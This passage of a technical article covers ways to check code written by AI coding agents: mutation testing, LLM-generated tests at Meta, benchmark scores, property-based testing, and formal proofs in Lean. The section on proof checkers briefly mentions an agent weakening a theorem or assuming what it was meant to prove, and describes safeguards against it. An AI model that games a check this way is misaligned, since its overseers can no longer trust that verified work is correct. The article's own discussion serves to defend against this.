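Some mutants survive because they make no observable difference. If order totals are always whole numbers, `total > 49` behaves the same as `total >= 50`. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) gives a similar example, replacing `x > 0` with `x != 0` when `x` can never be negative. Such mutants may make a perfect score impossible, and no program can recognise all of them, so somebody has to sort the survivors.

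Mutation testing is also slow. Trail of Bits calculates that running a five-minute suite against 1,000 mutants takes 83 hours. One of the company's tools saves time by trying crude changes first, such as deleting a line. If no test fails, it skips subtler changes to that line. Google's system, described in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), mutates only lines that a developer has just changed and shows surviving mutants during code review. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), also from Google, developers who saw mutants over a longer period wrote more tests, and tests that catch mutants also tend to catch real faults.

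A surviving mutant shows which input needs a test, but not what the correct output is. If the shop's code already contains the mistaken `total > 50`, the tool's mutant may be the correct `total >= 50`, and an agent told to catch the mutant would write another generated test that locks in a bug. Trail of Bits warns of this and wants agents to stop and ask in such cases.

### Tests written to catch planted faults

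Meta has used mutants to direct a language model's test writing. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a concern, in this case privacy, and an example of a past bug. A model plants similar faults (the mutants) in the company's Android apps. If the existing tests miss a fault, the model writes a test that passes on the current code and fails on the faulty version.

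The system generated 571 tests for 10,795 classes. Of these tests, 277 ran no line that the existing tests didn't, so a team that judged tests by added coverage would have discarded them. Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%, although they thought only about a third were relevant to privacy. Their acceptance shows that they found the tests useful, but a count of real bugs caught would be stronger evidence. Because every test had to pass on the current code, none could reveal a bug that was already there.

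That system added tests to suites that people had built. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a whole suite from a written specification, without seeing the program. The benchmark has 165 command-line applications, each with a specification, a reference program, a reference suite, and a set of mutants that each violate one requirement. The median specification is about 5,600 words long, and each application has an average of 74 mutants. The same agents also wrote a program from each specification, and the researchers ran these programs against the reference suites.

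| Model | Generated tests that pass on the reference program | Mutants caught | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

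Most of the tests were correct, but together they missed a lot. In one application, a search command had to accept several files, and a mutant ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so the mutant passed its suite. In another, Opus 5 wrote a test that requested a script for a particular command shell but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so a mutant that returned a script for a different shell passed.

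The low scores come from a lack of test inputs that expose the mutants, rather than from uncertainty about the expected results. When the researchers let GPT-5.6 Sol run the reference program to look up any expected result, the share of correct tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Combining the suites from three models raised the score only to 59%, from 54% for the best single suite.

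These scores are lower than an ordinary mutation score would be because the researchers designed the mutants to be hard to catch. Of these mutants, 73% fail exactly one test in a reference suite that typically has several hundred. The reference programs also have bugs, which the benchmark counts as correct behaviour.

However, the agents had much more thorough specifications than most projects provide. For 30 applications with extensive documentation, the researchers replaced the specification with the developers' own documentation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. This was at least partly because the developers' documentation omits many of the requirements that the mutants violate. In a project with few tests and few written rules, telling an agent to write a complete suite is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

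### Rules, reference programs and recordings

Each test so far needed its own expected value. Three other techniques get expected results for many inputs from a single source, and each misses a different kind of fault. The table shows how each technique would perform if an agent's edit introduced one of the five faults.

| Technique | Example for the shop | Source of expected results | Faults caught, of five | Blind spot |
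|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based test | A larger order never pays more for delivery | A rule that somebody states | 1 | Wrong results that still obey the rule |
| Comparison with a reference program | The owner's spreadsheet, at every whole total from 0 to 100 | The other program | 5 | Mistakes that both programs share |
| Recorded behaviour | Charges at 20, 50 and 80 before the edit | The current code | 5 | Bugs that are already there, and inputs nobody recorded |

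The rule in the first row catches only the reversed comparison (`<`), because under the other four faults a larger order still never pays more. A stricter rule, that every order of 50 or more is free and every smaller one pays 5, would cover all five. It also needs the right inputs. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, give a formula for random testing. If a program is wrong on a share ε of inputs, the chance that it passes *k* random tests is

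(1 − ε)ᵏ

With `total > 50`, only one of the 1,001 whole-number totals from 0 to 1,000 gives a wrong charge, so ε is 1/1,001. A hundred random totals would miss it about 90% of the time. A person who knows where the boundary is can set the test to include 49, 50 and 51 every time.

Agents can write such tests themselves. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent that reads a Python package, works out rules the code should obey, and tests them on generated inputs. The agent found a variety of bugs with few false alarms. But when a rule fails, the agent itself has to judge whether the code or the rule is wrong.

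A reference program avoids that difficulty if somebody else wrote it, as when the agent that built TinyMonOS compared its own linker with an established one. If an agent is only tidying code, the last accepted version can serve as the reference, which means recording its behaviour on as many inputs as computing time allows.

A difference from a recording may also be what the user asked for. If the shop raises its threshold to 60, the recorded charge at 50 no longer matches, just as it wouldn't after an accidental edit. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by asking people. Their system selects changes that look risky, guesses what each is meant to do and what could go wrong, and writes tests that pass on the old code. It then runs them on the new code. At least one test failed for 7.9% of changes.

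The researchers sent 41 of these differences to the engineers responsible and asked whether each was intended. Eight turned out to be bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other 33 brought no confirmed bug, but engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss one. The tests were never added to the permanent suite. Recordings from an untested project could likewise serve as temporary checks for unintended changes.

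### Naming a technique is not enough

An experiment from September 2026 tried about thirty instructions that told an agent which technique to use, including property-based testing, mutation testing, comparison of two implementations, and several formal proof tools. Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had to implement the Zstandard compression format in Rust. The experiment ran each instruction 160 times and graded the results with hidden tests.

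No instruction led to much better results than the others, and agents with no instruction about testing did better than average. Judging by the records of the runs, this may be because agents usually wrote the tests they would have written anyway and added a token use of the named technique. In 63 of the 160 runs with one property-based testing library, the agent checked only one property. Agents told to compare two implementations never wrote two complete ones, and where a comparison could have caught a bug, they tended to put the same bug in both. Agents using proof tools mostly proved simple facts about arithmetic, which was rarely where the bugs were.

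Random inputs often tested little as well, because most were not valid compressed data and the program rejected them before its difficult parts ran. Ten of the 160 runs told to use random inputs generated well-formed ones, and about half of those found a real bug. Even tests aimed at the right code could miss a bug. Zstandard writes some data in one direction and reads it in the other, and agents often got the direction wrong. Some of their tests used data that is the same forwards and backwards, so they could not detect this mistake.

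A short set of instructions scored best. It told agents to list likely mistakes first and find inputs on which the right and wrong readings give different results. The margin was small and agents only partly followed the instructions, so this is weak evidence for that wording. In the shop example, this approach would lead an agent to test an order of 50, the only total for which "from 50" and "above 50" give different results.

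The experiment covers mainly one task and one model, and the agents got no guidance after the first prompt. It doesn't show that the techniques are ineffective when someone applies them well.

### What a proof adds

A formal proof is the strongest alternative to a test, because it covers every input. Somebody first writes a specification in a precise language. For the shop, it might be that for every total *t*,

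shipping(*t*) = 0 if *t* ≥ 50, and shipping(*t*) = 5 if *t* < 50

A person or a model then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a program such as Lean checks each step. If the code has `total > 50`, no valid proof exists, because the code is wrong for an order of 50.

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs because models already pass nearly all the tests. They gave a series of models 20 tasks from Verina, a set of small Lean programs with specifications. Success on the tests rose to or near 100% in the newer models, but no model succeeded at proving more than one task. The two results measure different skills, however, because the models wrote their own programs for the tests but had to write proofs about the benchmark's reference programs. The gap therefore doesn't show that the models' programs were wrong.

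A larger experiment in the same paper did ask models to prove their own code correct. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs that passed the tests in 142 of 189 Verina tasks. It proved 29 of those programs correct and none wrong. For the remaining 113, it found neither a proof nor a counterexample in 50 attempts at each. The researchers accept that most of the 113 are probably correct, but argue that a user still has no verified reason to trust them. That is true, but the lack of a proof is not evidence of a mistake.

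Newer results support the view that the provers were the weak point. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proved 188 of the 189 Verina tasks with an openly available model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at an average cost of about $0.06. These proofs again concern the benchmark's own programs, so they don't settle the 113 cases. But they show that failures to prove small programs in early 2026 were mostly due to the limits of the methods used at the time.

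Realistic code is still harder to verify. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) translated Rust programs into Lean, where proofs must handle details such as numbers too large for the computer's format. Their system resolved every Verina task but proved only 52.7% of 2,000 statements about the translated programs, with a limit of 30 minutes per statement. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that, on another set of Rust problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% but produced proofs for only 14%.

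### Is the specification right?

A proof shows that the code matches the specification, but the specification may not match what people want. An agent that misreads the delivery rule can write its misreading into the specification and prove that `total > 50` is correct. A faulty specification can also make a proof impossible. In the one Verina task that *Eureka* didn't prove, the specification left out a necessary condition, and the system proved that the statement was false.

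Specifications can also be too weak. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote one for a real bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, in a function that lists the rearrangements of a sequence that leave no item in its original place. The specification requires every rearrangement the code accepts to move every item. The developers' fix satisfies it and the faulty code doesn't, but code that rejected every rearrangement would also satisfy it. They left this gap deliberately because they wanted only to rule out one bug, but an agent could leave a similar gap by accident.

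Some parts of a program may have no specification at all. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression program that agents had written and proved. One of its main theorems is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Over 105 million runs on generated inputs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had proved anything, and the other was in Lean's supporting software.

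Like a test suite, the proof checker needs protection, because an agent could weaken the theorem or assume what it was supposed to prove. *Eureka* therefore checks that the statement is unchanged and rejects proofs with unapproved assumptions. The check on assumptions would also stop the trick in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), where a bug let Lean accept an absurd proof. The proof worked only under the assumption that Lean's compiler is correct, and Lean lists that assumption with the proof.

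Proofs are most useful when a person decides what to prove. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), which also deals with Zstandard, a programmer chose four properties of a table that the decoder relies on, such as that every state can be reached in exactly one way from each symbol. Several models could prove them in about 20 minutes, though they had to rewrite some of the code in a style that suits proofs. In the September experiment, agents chose the properties themselves and mostly proved things that didn't matter.

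For an ordinary project, this makes proof practical for small functions with exact rules, such as a price calculation. Proof is much less practical for a checkout that depends on a database, a payment company and a browser.

### Where to start with almost no tests

A project with almost no tests can't use every technique at once, and an agent could easily write more tests than anyone would review. The order below is a judgement based on the evidence above, because the experiments tested the techniques separately.

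1. **List the costliest mistakes.** These usually involve charging customers, deciding who may see what, or deleting and converting stored data. Meta's engineers also began with the riskiest changes, and half of the bugs they confirmed were serious.
2. **Test a few complete tasks.** For the shop, one test could place an order and check the amount charged and the saved record. Such a test runs a lot of code, and it keeps working when somebody reorganises the functions underneath.
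3. **Record values around each boundary.** An agent can run the delivery function at 49, 50 and 51 and list the charges. The owner confirms or corrects them, and only confirmed values join the protected suite.
4. **Plant faults in the same code.** Each survivor becomes a question for the owner, or a note that the fault changes nothing.
5. **Widen the checks.** Rules and reference programs can now cover more inputs, and a proof may be worthwhile for a small function with an exact specification. Every bug that a user reports should also leave a test behind.

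Agents shouldn't change an area of code unattended until it reaches the fourth step. This applies most of all to code that takes payments, grants access, or deletes or converts data, because undoing the edit won't refund a customer or restore a lost record. Large reorganisations of untested code should wait too, since they can change behaviour in many places at once. An agent can still propose changes to these areas by working in a copy without real customer data, for a person to review line by line.

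Work such as editing headings or internal reports can start sooner, because somebody will probably notice an agent's mistakes there and they are easy to fix. Meanwhile, the shop's owner can settle the first few expected values in minutes by answering what a customer is charged for an order of exactly 50, whether members ever pay for delivery, and what should happen to an order if the payment fails halfway.
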